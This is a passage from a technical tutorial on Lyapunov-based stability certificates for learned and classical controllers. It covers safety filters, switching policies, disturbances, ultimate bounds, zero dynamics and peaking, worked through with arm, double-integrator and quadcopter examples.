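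A policy without memory can cause the same trouble if it jumps. Suppose a policy commands −2x at tilts up to 0.3 and −2x + 0.3 beyond. V = x² strictly decreases at every nonzero tilt. Yet above 0.3 the equation is dx/dt = −(x − 0.3), so an arm that starts at 0.5 approaches 0.3 but never reaches it, and the policy would move the arm on towards upright only if it did. Jumps are common in practice. Grüne and Kellett (2014), in *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, note that discontinuous closed loops arise from both model predictive control, which re-optimises a short plan at every step, and event-based control, which updates the command only when a set condition is met. The filter can also add jumps, as it did for the double integrator with α = 1.

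The condition dV/dt ≤ −αV rules out both failures, because the arm that stalls at 0.3 eventually violates it for every α > 0. The condition also covers a policy that draws its commands at random, as long as each command passes the check.

When the plant is random, the filter can check only the expected change in V. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows that if the expected rate of change is negative at every state with V ≤ c except the target, then a run that starts at V(0) stays in that set and converges to the target with probability at least 1 − V(0)/c. For example, a run that starts at V(0) = c/4 converges with probability at least 75%.

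### Staying inside the certified region

Designers often verify the decrease condition on a box, which is a range for each state variable, because verification programs need an explicitly defined region. But the state can leave the box even while V is falling. Take the double integrator with V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² and α = 1, and suppose the designer has verified the condition for all positions and velocities between −1 and 1. A mass at position 0.9, moving outwards at a speed of 0.9, is inside the box. The command u = −(x₁ + x₂) satisfies the decrease condition, but it doesn't stop the mass in time. The mass passes position 1 after about 0.13 units of time and leaves the box, although V has been falling throughout. The designer has verified nothing outside the box, so it is not known whether any allowed command there satisfies the condition.

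A sublevel set solves this problem. On the edge x₁ = 1, V equals 1 + x₂ + x₂², which has a minimum of 0.75 at x₂ = −0.5. By symmetry, the minimum is the same on the other three edges. If a state starts with V below 0.75, V would have to rise to at least 0.75 for the state to leave the box, and V cannot rise. The set where V is below 0.75 is an ellipse that covers about 68% of the box. The mass in the example started at V = 2.43, well outside the ellipse.

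The piece of the sublevel set around the target must also be bounded. The function V = x²/(1 + x²)² is zero at upright and positive at every other tilt, but it shrinks again at large tilts. The states with V ≤ 0.16 are all tilts of size at most 0.5 or at least 2. If the arm starts at a tilt of 2 and the policy keeps commanding zero torque, the arm falls further over while V decreases at a rate of at least 1.2V. A filter with α = 1 would pass every one of these commands, even though the tilt would grow without limit if the linear equation were exact. *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (2026) avoids the problem by using only the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the target and requiring it to be compact. A state that moves continuously cannot leave this piece for another unless V first rises above the set's limit.

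In discrete time the state moves in steps, so it could cross such a gap. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore surround the verified box with a larger one that contains every state the plant can reach from the verified box in one step. They compute the lowest value c* of V in the space between the two boxes and choose a level c below it. If a verified state has V < c, the next state has a still lower V. That next state lies in the larger box but cannot be in the space between the boxes, where V is at least c*, so it is in the verified box. The same argument applies at every later step.

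Yang and colleagues found that choosing the largest sublevel set inside the box can be needlessly cautious. In their example, each coordinate obeys x_next = x + 0.1u, with u = −x and V equal to the squared distance from the target. The box is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Every step shrinks the state by 10%, so a run that starts in the square never leaves it. But the largest sublevel set in the square is the inscribed disc, which covers 79% of it. Their method certifies the states in the box that are below a chosen level of V, after checking directly that the next state is also in the box. The level can then be high enough to include the corners. States in the box but above the chosen level get no guarantee.

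### From V back to distance

The lemma bounds V, whereas an operator is interested in the distance to the target. Suppose that constants k₁ and k₂ satisfy k₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ k₂|x|² throughout the certified region. Then

k₁|x(t)|² ≤ V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt) ≤ k₂|x(0)|²e^(−αt),

and therefore |x(t)| ≤ √(k₂/k₁)·|x(0)|e^(−αt/2). Dawson and colleagues give this result, exponential stability, for any positive power of the distance in place of the square.

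The factor √(k₂/k₁) matters because the distance may grow before it shrinks. For the double integrator's V, k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 1.5, so the distance can exceed its starting value by up to 73%. Suppose the mass starts at rest at position 1 and the policy pushes it towards the target with a force of 3. At first, every command satisfies the condition and V falls. But the distance includes velocity as well as position, so it rises from 1 to about 1.07 before the push starts to violate the condition.

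The function x²/(1 + x²)² lacked a lower bound that grows with distance. In discrete time, this bound follows if V falls by at least m|x|² at each step, because V cannot go below zero and so must have been at least m|x|² before the fall. The upper bound also turns this decrease into a uniform rate. If V ≤ k₂|x|², then V loses at least the fraction m/k₂ of its value at each step. Bof and colleagues prove exponential stability this way. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) uses the same argument to find an ellipsoid on which V shrinks by a fixed factor under every disturbance sequence that its model allows.

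For a fixed, continuous V on a bounded region, such bounds always exist, but they may be more complicated functions of the distance than a multiple of its square. They can be hard to find for a neural network after training, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli include a network design, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, whose constants μ and ν the designer sets in advance. It guarantees μ²|x|²/2 ≤ V ≤ ν²|x|²/2, so the distance can exceed its starting value by a factor of at most ν/μ. Their networks that are convex in the state guarantee only the lower bound by design.

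If V depends explicitly on time, it can decrease even when the plant's state does not change. Let V = x²e^(−t), and let the policy hold the arm at a tilt of x = 0.3 with a constant torque of −0.3. V still falls at a rate equal to its own value. Bof and colleagues exclude this case by requiring bounds on V that do not change with time.

### Switching between policies

Suppose a robot operates in discrete time and has two policies, each with its own valid Lyapunov function. Policy A takes the state (x₁, x₂) to (0, 2x₁), and policy B takes it to (2x₂, 0). Either policy used alone brings every state to zero in two steps. The function V_A = 5x₁² + x₂² falls by at least 20% at every step under A, and V_B = x₁² + 5x₂² does the same under B.

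Now let the robot alternate between them, starting at (1, 0), and check each command with the function that belongs to the active policy:

| Active policy | State before | State after | Value checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | V_A falls from 5 to 4 |
| B | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | V_B falls from 20 to 16 |
| A | (4, 0) | (0, 8) | V_A falls from 80 to 64 |

Every check passes with a uniform rate of decrease, but the distance to the target doubles at each step. The certificate value increases at the switches, where V_A has just fallen to 4 and is replaced by V_B, which equals 20 at the same state.

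A common Lyapunov function removes the problem. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) defines it as a positive definite function, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, that decreases under every member of a family of closed loops. If it decreases at a uniform rate, the comparison lemma applies regardless of the order and timing of the switches. A filter with a fixed V has the same effect, so the operator can replace the policy mid-run. By contrast, *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) certifies fixed learned policies and leaves stability during updates and exploration to further analysis.

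Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, applied a common Lyapunov function to a simulated quadcopter. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses among 81 settings of a feedback controller, ten times a second. In the nominal model, each setting gives a linear equation dz/dt = A_i z for the tracking error z, which has 14 components, apart from a term for the motion of the reference. They found a single quadratic function V = zᵀPz that satisfies

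A_iᵀP + PA_i ≤ −Q for all 81 settings,

where P and Q are positive definite matrices and "≤" means that the difference between the two sides has no positive eigenvalue. The network may therefore switch at will, and the guarantee also covers the random choices it makes while exploring during training.

They then chose a sublevel set of V that fits inside their limits on tracking error, and tested it in 700 simulated flights starting at 5% to 90% of the set's maximum V. They ran a fixed setting, five trained networks and purely random switching, each from the same 100 starting states. V never exceeded the maximum. The reward had no safety penalty, so training could focus on performance, and the trained networks reduced average hover error by about 18% compared with the fixed setting.

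Tsai and colleagues also built a second library of 81 settings with a wider spread. Each setting was stable alone, but the same search found no common P. Networks trained on this library flew safely in every nominal test. When the simulation added a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, they stayed within the physical safety limits in 2% of flights, while networks using the certified library did so in all of them. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe. The theorem does not explain the difference at 60 milliseconds, since it assumes an exact model without delay or motor saturation, and the second library also contained more aggressive settings. The failed search also does not prove that switching within the second library is unstable. A common quadratic V is sufficient for stability under switching, but a V of another shape might exist.

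### Targets that move

V measures closeness to a specific target. If a planner or an operator moves the target during the run, V changes too, even if the policy and the formula for V stay the same.

Holding the arm at a target tilt r takes a constant torque of −r to balance gravity. Engineers call this the feed-forward torque. Adding the usual feedback gives u = −r − 2(x − r). Without a disturbance, the error e = x − r then obeys de/dt = −e, and V = e² falls at a rate of 2V. Without the feed-forward term, the arm would settle at 2r.

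Suppose the target alternates between 0 and 0.2 every 0.5 units of time. Between changes, the error is multiplied by e^(−0.5), about 0.61. At each change, it jumps by 0.2. Once the motion repeats, an error of size E just after one change shrinks to 0.61E, and the next change turns it into 0.2 − 0.61E, which must equal E. This gives E ≈ 0.12, and the error just before each change is about 0.08. The arm swings forever between tilts of about 0.08 and 0.12 and reaches neither target. Every command passes the check because V falls at the full rate between changes. But at each change V jumps to 2.7 times its value just before the change, which breaks the continuity that the comparison lemma requires.

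The lemma still applies between target changes, so we can use it to calculate how long the planner must hold each target for the error to become small. If the planner holds each target for T units of time, the error just before a change is 0.2/(e^T + 1), which is below 0.01 for T = 3.

When the target moves smoothly, V does not jump. Schuster handles this case with an equation of motion for the error that depends on time as well as on the error itself. A policy that knows the target's motion in advance can cancel its effect with feed-forward, and the error then converges as it would for a fixed target. Otherwise the motion acts on the error like a disturbance. In the quadcopter study, the reference path has a bounded fourth derivative, and the theorem guarantees an error bound proportional to the bound on that derivative. The path stops at the hover point after five seconds, and in the nominal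 model the error converges to zero only after that.

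## Asymptotic stability, practical stability and ultimate boundedness

The convergence results so far assumed no disturbance. If we restore the disturbance d, which can be as large as 0.1, and use the control law u = −2x, the arm follows dx/dt = −x + d. Under a steady push of 0.1, it settles at a tilt of 0.1 rather than upright.

Even so, every command passes the check, because the filter computes dV/dt from a model that omits d. For V = x², that model gives exactly dV/dt = −2V. At a tilt of 0.05 the computed value is −0.005, but under a push of 0.1 the true value is +0.005, so V is rising when the filter's calculation shows it falling. The arm stays near its target without converging to it. Control theory has separate terms for staying near a target and converging to it, but published results are not always described with the correct term.

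### Convergence without a disturbance

Asymptotic stability requires the state both to stay near the target, if it starts near enough, and to converge to it. Convergence alone is not enough. If the angle of a turntable obeys dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ, every starting angle leads to zero, but a turntable that starts slightly past zero makes almost a full turn before it gets there. One inequality covers both properties:

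|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t),

where β(r, t) is zero for r = 0, grows with r, and falls to zero as t increases. Exponential stability also fixes the form of the decay:

|x(t)| ≤ M|x(0)|e^(−λt), with constants M, λ > 0.

The arm under u = −x − x³ is asymptotically but not exponentially stable. Its equation is dx/dt = −x³, with the solution x(t) = x(0)/√(1 + 2x(0)²t), which eventually shrinks like 1/√(2t), slower than any exponential. By Schuster's test, which does not require the solution, the target is exponentially stable exactly when the linearised equation is. Here the linearised equation is dx/dt = 0, whose solutions stay constant instead of converging to the target.

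The missing exponential rate also makes the arm easier to push away from upright. Near upright the restoring term x³ is tiny, so a steady push of 0.1 tilts the arm to about 0.46, where x³ = 0.1. Under u = −2x, the same push tilts it to only 0.1.

### Bounds under a persistent disturbance

Input-to-state stability adds a term for the disturbance:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D),

where D is the largest size the disturbance reaches, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The concept goes back to a 1989 paper by Sontag. The input need not be a physical push. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, also lists estimation errors and tracking signals. With a strong enough motor, the arm under u = −2x has this property with γ(D) = D, yet it does not converge to upright while the push lasts.

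Asymptotic stability without a disturbance does not guarantee input-to-state stability. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, asks four things about a plant that converges from every starting state when undisturbed. Under a bounded input, does the solution exist for all time, and does it stay bounded? Does a small input keep the state small, and does a fading input let it converge? For linear plants the answer is always yes, but for nonlinear ones it can be no. Take

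dx/dt = −x + x²d.

With d = 0, every state converges exponentially, but with a constant d = 0.1, a state that starts above 10 grows to infinity in finite time. This threshold is 1/d, so a weaker disturbance raises it but does not remove it.

Often an engineer knows a single limit on the disturbance and needs a single radius. The solutions are uniformly ultimately bounded with ultimate bound b if, for each allowed starting distance a, there is a time T such that

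|x(0)| ≤ a implies |x(t)| ≤ b for all t ≥ T.

"Uniformly" means that T does not depend on when the run begins. The definition does not limit how large b can be. For the arm under u = −2x, 0.15 and 0.8 are both ultimate bounds, though 0.8 is too large to be of much use.

Practical stability requires that the designer can make the ball as small as desired. Chaillet and Loría (2018), in *Uniform Semiglobal Practical Asymptotic Stability for Non-autonomous Cascaded Systems and Applications*, define a strong version. For any two radii Δ > δ > 0, some setting of the design parameters must ensure that every run starting within Δ of the target satisfies

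|x(t)| ≤ δ + β(|x(0)|, t).

They call the property semiglobal because Δ can be arbitrarily large, and practical because δ can be arbitrarily small. The function β may differ from one setting to another.

For the arm, the design parameter can be the gain K in u = −(1 + K)x. This gives dx/dt = −Kx + d, and the tilt settles within 0.1/K of upright, which is 0.1 for K = 1 and 0.01 for K = 10. No finite K makes the tilt converge to zero under a steady push, so the arm is practically but not asymptotically stable. The ball can still shrink despite the motor's limit, because at larger tilts the motor gives its full torque, which brings the arm back from any tilt below 0.9. But Δ cannot exceed 0.9, so the property is not semiglobal.

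A plant can have an ultimate bound without being practically stable. Suppose the angle sensor reads 0.05 too high and there is no other disturbance. The control law becomes u = −(1 + K)(x + 0.05), and the arm settles at x = −0.05(1 + 1/K). Its tilt is 0.1 for K = 1 and 0.056 for K = 9, and no gain brings it below 0.05. A trained network with fixed weights also gives a ball of one fixed size. A result about such a network establishes only an ultimate bound unless its developers also show how retraining, or some adjustable gain, can make the ball as small as desired.

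Definitions of practical stability differ in how many parameter values must work. Chaillet and Loría require only one for each pair of radii. *Automated tuning of bifurcations via feedback* requires every value of its parameter ε below some threshold to work, so lowering ε further preserves the property. Under Chaillet and Loría's weaker definition, adjusting the parameter too far can lose it.

### Deriving the ultimate bound

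For the arm under u = −2x, with V = x² and |d| ≤ 0.1,

dV/dt = 2x(−x + d) ≤ −2V + 0.2√V.

The square root makes this awkward to solve, so set W = √V, which is the size of the tilt. Wherever W > 0, the chain rule gives dW/dt = (dV/dt)/(2√V), and therefore

dW/dt ≤ −W + 0.1.

By the comparison lemma, W stays below the solution of the corresponding equation:

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + 0.1(1 − e^(−t)).

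(W has a kink at zero, where the upper right-hand derivative replaces dW/dt.) For an initial tilt of 0.5, the bound is 0.1 + 0.4e^(−t). It falls to 0.15 when e^(−t) = 1/8, at t = ln 8 ≈ 2.1. The tilt can take up to 3.7 units of time to fall to 0.11 and up to 6.0 to fall to 0.101. It may never fall below 0.1, because under a steady push of 0.1 the inequality becomes an equality.

Schuster obtains an ultimate bound for the same equation, with d = δ sin t, without solving it. V falls whenever |x| > δ. If V starts above a level slightly higher than its value at |x| = δ, it must fall to that level, and it cannot rise above it again because V is decreasing there. For δ = 0.1 the argument gives any bound above 0.1, while the arm settles into a swing of amplitude 0.071. The bound is larger because it has to hold for the worst disturbance of that size, which is a steady push, whereas an alternating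 push partly cancels its own effect.

For plants with more state variables, the usual target is an inequality with a constant:

dV/dt ≤ −αV + c.

The comparison lemma then gives

V(t) ≤ e^(−αt)V(0) + (c/α)(1 − e^(−αt)),

so V eventually falls below any level above c/α. To reach this form, one has to remove products of the state and the disturbance. Tsai and colleagues do this for their quadcopter with Young's inequality, 2ab ≤ εa² + b²/ε for any ε > 0. It splits the product into a part that the decrease of V can absorb and a part that depends on the disturbance alone.

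For the arm with ε = 1, this means 2xd ≤ x² + d², so dV/dt ≤ −V + 0.01. The limit on the tilt is again √0.01 = 0.1, but the guaranteed time to get within 0.15 grows from 2.1 to about 3.0 because the split halves the rate of decrease in the bound.

In discrete time the inequality is

V_{k+1} ≤ (1 − a)V_k + c, with 0 < a < 1.

Applying it repeatedly gives

V_k ≤ (1 − a)^k V_0 + c[1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] ≤ (1 − a)^k V_0 + c/a.

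At V = c/a, the decrease aV equals c, the most the disturbance can add in one step. With a = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, V can therefore stay at 0.01, which is 100 times c. If V = x², where x is an arm's tilt from upright, a disturbance that could tilt an upright arm by 0.01 in one step can hold it at a tilt of 0.1.

### When the bound on V says little about distance

Suppose that k₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ k₂|x|², and that V falls whenever the state is at least a distance μ from the target. It is tempting to take μ as the ultimate bound. But inside the ball of radius μ, V may be as high as k₂μ². A state that leaves the ball with this value can move farther out while V falls, as long as k₁|x|² ≤ k₂μ². The bound is therefore

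|x| ≤ √(k₂/k₁)·μ.

Schuster states the theorem for general bounds on V. If V decreases outside the small ball only out to some radius r, the theorem also requires √(k₂/k₁)·μ < r. Otherwise the state might leave the region where the designer showed that V decreases.

The factor can be large. For the double integrator, V = x₁² + (x₂ + kx₁)² allows faster convergence as k increases, but its sublevel sets become long and thin. Suppose that raising k also shrinks the radius outside which V falls, from 0.1 in proportion to 1/k:

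| k | Factor √(k₂/k₁) | V falls outside radius | Resulting bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 0.033 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 102 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

The bound for k = 10 is correct, but it excludes almost nothing if the designer is interested in positions and velocities between −1 and 1. It also grows as k increases, although the radius in the third column shrinks. Chaillet and Loría allow V to change with the design parameters, so they also require the converted radius, here √(k₂/k₁)·μ, to tend to zero along with μ, but for the V in the table it does not.

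The sublevel set gives more information than the distance bound. For k = 10, the sublevel set that contains the ball of radius 0.01 has V ≤ 0.0102. Since x₁² ≤ V, the position is within 0.10 of the target, and almost all of the distance bound of 1.02 comes from the velocity. If only the position matters, the bound is therefore about ten times tighter.

Tsai and colleagues limit each of the 14 components of their tracking error separately. With V = zᵀPz and a limit z̄ᵢ on component i, a sublevel set V ≤ ρ stays within that limit if ρ ≤ z̄ᵢ²/(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The smallest of these 14 values is the highest usable level. The level must also be high enough that V cannot rise at the boundary under the disturbance. If the disturbance is too strong, no level meets both requirements, and the theorem does not apply.

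### What exact convergence requires

To hold the arm still and upright against a constant push d, the policy must apply a torque of u = −d. A continuous policy that depends only on the tilt always outputs the same torque at x = 0, so it can balance at most one constant push. No such policy, hand-designed or learned, can make the arm converge exactly to upright under every push of up to 0.1.

The loop can still be asymptotically stable if the disturbance vanishes at the target. If |d| ≤ c|x| with c < 1, then dV/dt ≤ −2(1 − c)V under u = −2x, and the tilt converges exponentially. Some model errors are of this type. The running example approximates gravity's torque, sin x, as x, and the error is at most |x|³/6, which is zero at upright. The tilt also converges if the disturbance fades to zero over time and the loop is input-to-state stable.

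Integral action deals with a constant push. The controller accumulates the tilt in an extra variable z and adds it to the command:

u = −2x − z, with dz/dt = x.

The arm and z can both come to rest only if x = 0 and z = d, so z comes to match the push by accumulating the error that the push causes. The closed loop is linear and stable, and the tilt converges to zero for any constant d that the motor can balance.

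A filter based on V = x² can interfere with integral action. Suppose the push is 0.1, z has reached 0.1, and the arm is at x = −0.01. The integral law commands −0.08, which together with the push gives dx/dt = +0.01 and moves the arm back toward upright. The filter's model leaves out the push and predicts dx/dt = −0.09, which would increase V, so the filter overrides a good command. A certificate for this controller has to include z in the state.

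Industrial robots commonly use PID control, whose command combines the error, its integral and its derivative. Chaillet and Loría consider a robot arm with an unknown gravity load and sketch a proof that its joints converge exactly to a fixed target from starting errors of any size, provided the gains are large enough for that size. Their result also covers the electrical dynamics of the motors. The motor currents initially differ from their intended values, but the difference decays exponentially, so it acts on the arm as a fading disturbance.

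Another method is a command that switches sign at the target, such as

u = −2x − 0.2·sign(x).

The extra torque always exceeds the push and opposes the tilt, so |x| falls at a rate of at least |x| + 0.1. From a tilt of 0.4, the arm is upright within ln 5 ≈ 1.6 units of time, and it stays there even if the push varies. However, the command jumps back and forth at upright, in the ideal model infinitely fast. If the designer replaces the jump with a steep slope over a narrow band of tilts, the arm is again only practically stable, which means it is guaranteed to reach and stay in a ball around upright whose radius shrinks with the width of the band.

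The following table compares the largest tilt that remains after a long time, assuming an ideal motor and sensor:

| Control law | Steady push of 0.1 | Push of 0.1 sin t |
|---|---|---|
| −2x | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| −11x | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −2x with integral action | 0 | 0.1 |
| −2x − 0.2·sign(x) | 0 | 0 |

Integral action removes the effect of the steady push but makes the effect of the oscillating push worse than under plain u = −2x, because the push changes before the integrator state z has adapted to it. The claim that a controller "converges despite disturbances" can therefore be true for one kind of disturbance and false for another with the same maximum size.

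### The ball that training leaves out

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not force a network to output exactly the right command at the target. Suppose a network has learned u = −2x + 0.05. This controller acts like the law −2x under a steady push of 0.05, so the arm settles at a tilt of 0.05 even in still air. No V that is zero at upright can decrease at every other state, because the state does not move at x = 0.05.

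Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) meet this problem in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* when they fit certificates to already trained policies. Under their theorem, the target is asymptotically stable if a decrease condition holds at every other state and the policy's command at the target is zero. They observe that policies from reinforcement learning often converge only to a neighbourhood of the target, so they exclude a ball around it from both training and checking. The ball's radius is 0.05 for a pendulum, or about 3 degrees when the pendulum is at rest, and 0.5 for a cart with a pole.

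The check therefore supports convergence to a neighbourhood, although the theorem is about asymptotic stability. This neighbourhood may be larger than the excluded ball. If the decrease condition holds everywhere outside the ball with a uniform rate, the state must eventually enter the ball, but nothing is known about its behaviour inside, and it can leave again.

Suppose the arm's policy is sound at tilts of 0.05 and above but commands full outward torque just below 0.05. With control steps of 0.1 units of time, a single step can carry the arm from 0.05 to 0.16. The policy then brings it back, and the cycle repeats. The ultimate bound is 0.16, more than three times the radius of the ball. Under the certificates of Long and colleagues, a state that has just left the ball can move even farther out for several steps, because V has to fall only on a weighted average over the next 15 or 20 steps.

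One can recover asymptotic stability by proving it separately near the target, as Pauli and Barreau do with their linear law. That proof has to cover the whole excluded ball and every state that a run can reach after leaving it. Many tasks don't require asymptotic stability. For example, a gripper that has to come within a centimetre of an object needs a bound of one centimetre on its error, but the error doesn't have to tend to zero.

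### Reaching the goal in finite time

Some methods take the neighbourhood itself as the goal. In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) supervise a robot arm that follows motions learned from demonstrations. The goal is a region in which the robot's hand is within a chosen tolerance of the target position and nearly at rest. They guarantee that the hand reaches this region in a finite number of steps and avoids all obstacles on the way. They contrast this with Lyapunov methods, which they say guarantee only asymptotic convergence.

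Their method, symbolic control, needs no V. It divides the positions and velocities of the hand into a finite grid of cells and allows a finite set of accelerations. For each cell and acceleration, a program computes every cell the hand could reach in one step, given bounds on the disturbance and the measurement error. It then computes the winning set, the cells from which some choice of accelerations leads safely to the goal despite any disturbance within its bounds. One can build such a set by starting from the goal and repeatedly adding cells from which some acceleration leads only to cells already in the set.

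At run time, the supervisor accepts the ordinary tracking command if every cell it might lead to is in the winning set. Otherwise it substitutes an acceleration from the stored table. Passing this test at every step keeps the goal reachable but does not guarantee that the hand reaches it, because the test also accepts commands that let the hand hover among winning cells. A filter that required only dV/dt ≤ 0 had the same weakness. To guarantee arrival by a deadline, each command would also have to reduce the worst-case number of steps remaining.

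In 300 simulated runs, Kumar and colleagues set the tolerance at 40 mm and counted a run as successful if the robot reached the goal region within a time limit without colliding or violating a constraint. Their supervisor succeeded in 95.67% of runs, compared with 65.67% for a filter that combined a CLF with a control barrier function. The supervisor caused no collisions, and its failures were mainly time-outs and violations of joint limits, which the grid does not represent. On a physical arm, with a tolerance of 10 mm, the reported final errors were between 8.8 and 9.6 mm. These errors are just within the tolerance, and the specification does not require the controller to reduce them further.

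A Lyapunov certificate can also give a deadline, but not if the rate at which V decreases is unknown. If V falls at a known uniform rate, the comparison lemma gives a deadline for entering any ball larger than the ultimate bound, such as 2.1 units of time for the arm to get within 0.15. The ultimate bound continues to hold at all later times, whereas the specification of Kumar and colleagues ends when the hand reaches the goal.

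### Reading a stability claim

A complete stability claim includes the ball the state stays in, the time by which the state is inside it, and the disturbances for which this holds. For the arm under u = −2x, the claim is that from any tilt up to 0.5, and under any push up to 0.1, the tilt is within 0.15 after 2.1 units of time and remains there. Saying only that the arm is stable leaves out most of this useful information. The state takes longer to reach a smaller ball, and a stronger push requires a larger ball. At a push of 0.5, the motor can no longer bring the arm back from a tilt of 0.5.

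Readers can easily overlook which disturbances a stability guarantee covers. Tsai and colleagues prove input-to-state stability and uniform ultimate boundedness for their quadcopter, but the only disturbance in their theorem is the motion of the reference path. In simulated wind of 2 metres per second, which the theorem does not cover, all flights under the learned policies stayed within the physical safety limits, but 18% missed the deadline for arriving at the hover point. Among the flights that arrived, the average hover error was 9.9 cm, compared with 1.1 cm in still air.

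## Certifying part of the state and certifying all of it

Designers often build V from tracking errors, such as the differences between a robot's joint angles and their targets, because motors act on these variables directly. Such a V is zero whenever the tracking errors are zero, whatever the values of the other state variables, so the states with V = 0 form a surface in the state space instead of a single point. If V falls towards zero, the state approaches this surface, but V does not restrict how the state moves along it.

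A cart-pole is a motorised cart on a track with a freely swinging pole hinged to it. If V depends only on the cart's position and speed, the filter can bring the cart to its target with V falling at every step while the pole, which started near upright, topples over. If the pole instead hangs below the cart, like a load on a crane, friction brings it to rest and the same V is adequate. If V depends only on the pole's angle and angular speed, a cart that is moving while the pole is held exactly upright keeps rolling at constant speed until the track ends, because any acceleration would tip the pole.

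The motion left in the rest of the state when the certified variables are held at zero is called the zero dynamics. They are unstable for the upright pole on a parked cart and stable for the hanging one. (The surface V = 0 is not the same as the set b = 0, where the command has no leverage on V. That set contains the surface but is usually larger.)

### An example with two variables

Let η be a tracking error and z a variable that the motor affects only through η:

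dη/dt = −2η and dz/dt = 0.5z + η.

The designer certifies V = η², which falls at a rate of 4V from every state. Start at η = 0.1 and z = 0. Then η = 0.1e^(−2t) and z = 0.04(e^(0.5t) − e^(−2t)). The table also gives z for a second plant that differs only in one sign, dz/dt = −0.5z + η:

| t | Certified V = η² | z if dz/dt = 0.5z + η | z if dz/dt = −0.5z + η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
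| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5.9 | 0.0004 |

V takes the same values in both plants, so no record of V can distinguish them. The plants differ in their zero dynamics, which are dz/dt = 0.5z for the first and dz/dt = −0.5z for the second. In the second plant, z peaks at about 0.03 shortly before t = 1 and then returns to zero. In the first, z can grow even if the tracking error is zero from the start. Starting from η = 0 and z = 0.01, V stays at zero while z reaches 1.5 by t = 10.

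### A certificate for both variables

For the second plant, a weighted sum of the two squares certifies the full state. Let V = ση² + z² with σ > 0. Then

dV/dt = −4ση² + 2ηz − z² = −(z − η)² − (4σ − 1)η²,

which is negative at every state except the target exactly when σ > 1/4. The weight has to be large enough for the fall in η² to outweigh the push that η gives to z. A larger σ improves the guaranteed rate, from 0.70V for σ = 1 to 0.97V for σ = 10, but loosens the bound on z. From η = 0.1 and z = 0, V starts at 0.01σ, so the certificate allows z to reach 0.1 for σ = 1 and 0.32 for σ = 10. No σ works for the first plant, because dV/dt = z² > 0 on the surface η = 0.

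Compton, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *Constructive Nonlinear Control of Underactuated Systems via Zero Dynamics Policies*. Write e for the certified variables and z for the rest. If the controller drives e to zero exponentially and the zero dynamics are exponentially stable, older theorems supply a Lyapunov function for each part, Vₑ(e) and V_z(z). The sum V = σVₑ + V_z then satisfies

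dV/dt ≤ −σk₁|e|² − k₂|z|² + k₃L|e||z|.

Here k₁ and k₂ are the rates at which the two functions fall, k₃ bounds the slope of V_z, and L bounds how strongly e disturbs the motion of z. The right-hand side is negative away from the target if σ > k₃²L²/(4k₁k₂). For the two-variable example, k₁ = 4, k₂ = 1, k₃ = 2 and L = 1, so the threshold for σ is again 1/4.

The theorem therefore has four premises:

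- the surface e = 0 is invariant, meaning that at every state on it some command keeps the state on it;
- the zero dynamics on the surface are exponentially stable;
- the motors have enough leverage on e for a controller to drive it to zero exponentially;
- the effect of e on the motion of z grows at most in proportion to e, so that L is finite.

For a smooth plant, L is finite on any bounded region, so the conclusion holds for starting states close enough to the target. It extends to every starting state only if one value of L works everywhere.

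When a disturbance keeps e from reaching zero, the zero dynamics determine how much of the remaining error reaches z. In the second plant, an ultimate bound of 0.1 on η gives d|z|/dt ≤ −0.5|z| + 0.1, so z ends up within 0.2 of zero. If the zero dynamics decayed at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the bound on z would be 2. If they are unstable, no bound on η gives a bound on z.

### When faster convergence makes things worse

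Making the certified part of the state converge faster shortens the time it disturbs the rest, but does not in general stabilise the whole. Sussmann and Kokotovic (1989) show this in *Peaking and stabilization* for cascades in which a linear part drives a nonlinear part. The reason is that, although feedback can make a controllable linear plant converge as fast as one likes, the state generally travels far from the target first, which is called peaking.

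For an example, let η₁ and η₂ be the position and velocity of a unit mass under the control law u = −k²η₁ − 2kη₂, which returns the mass to its target faster as k increases. The function V = k²η₁² + (η₂ + kη₁)² falls at a rate of at least kV, so every command passes a check with α = k. Let the uncertified variable obey

dz/dt = −0.5z − 0.5η₂z³.

With the mass at rest on its target, this is the stable equation dz/dt = −0.5z. Now start the mass at rest at η₁ = 1. As it returns, η₂ is negative and the cubic term pushes z away from zero. Writing the equation in terms of 1/z² makes it linear, and the solution shows that z converges exactly when |z(0)| < 1 + 1/k:

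| k | Highest speed of the mass | z converges if its starting size is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1.01 |

If z starts at 1.5, it shrinks immediately under the slow controller (k = 1). With k = 10, z grows to infinity before t = 0.17, even though V falls at the required rate the whole time. The theorem's fourth premise fails here because, with the factor z³, no single L works everywhere.

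The harm in this example comes from the large velocity needed to return the mass quickly, not from the fast convergence itself. If η₁ = e^(−kt) acted on z directly, through dz/dt = −0.5z + 0.5η₁z³, then z would converge whenever |z(0)| < √(1 + k), so a faster controller would help.

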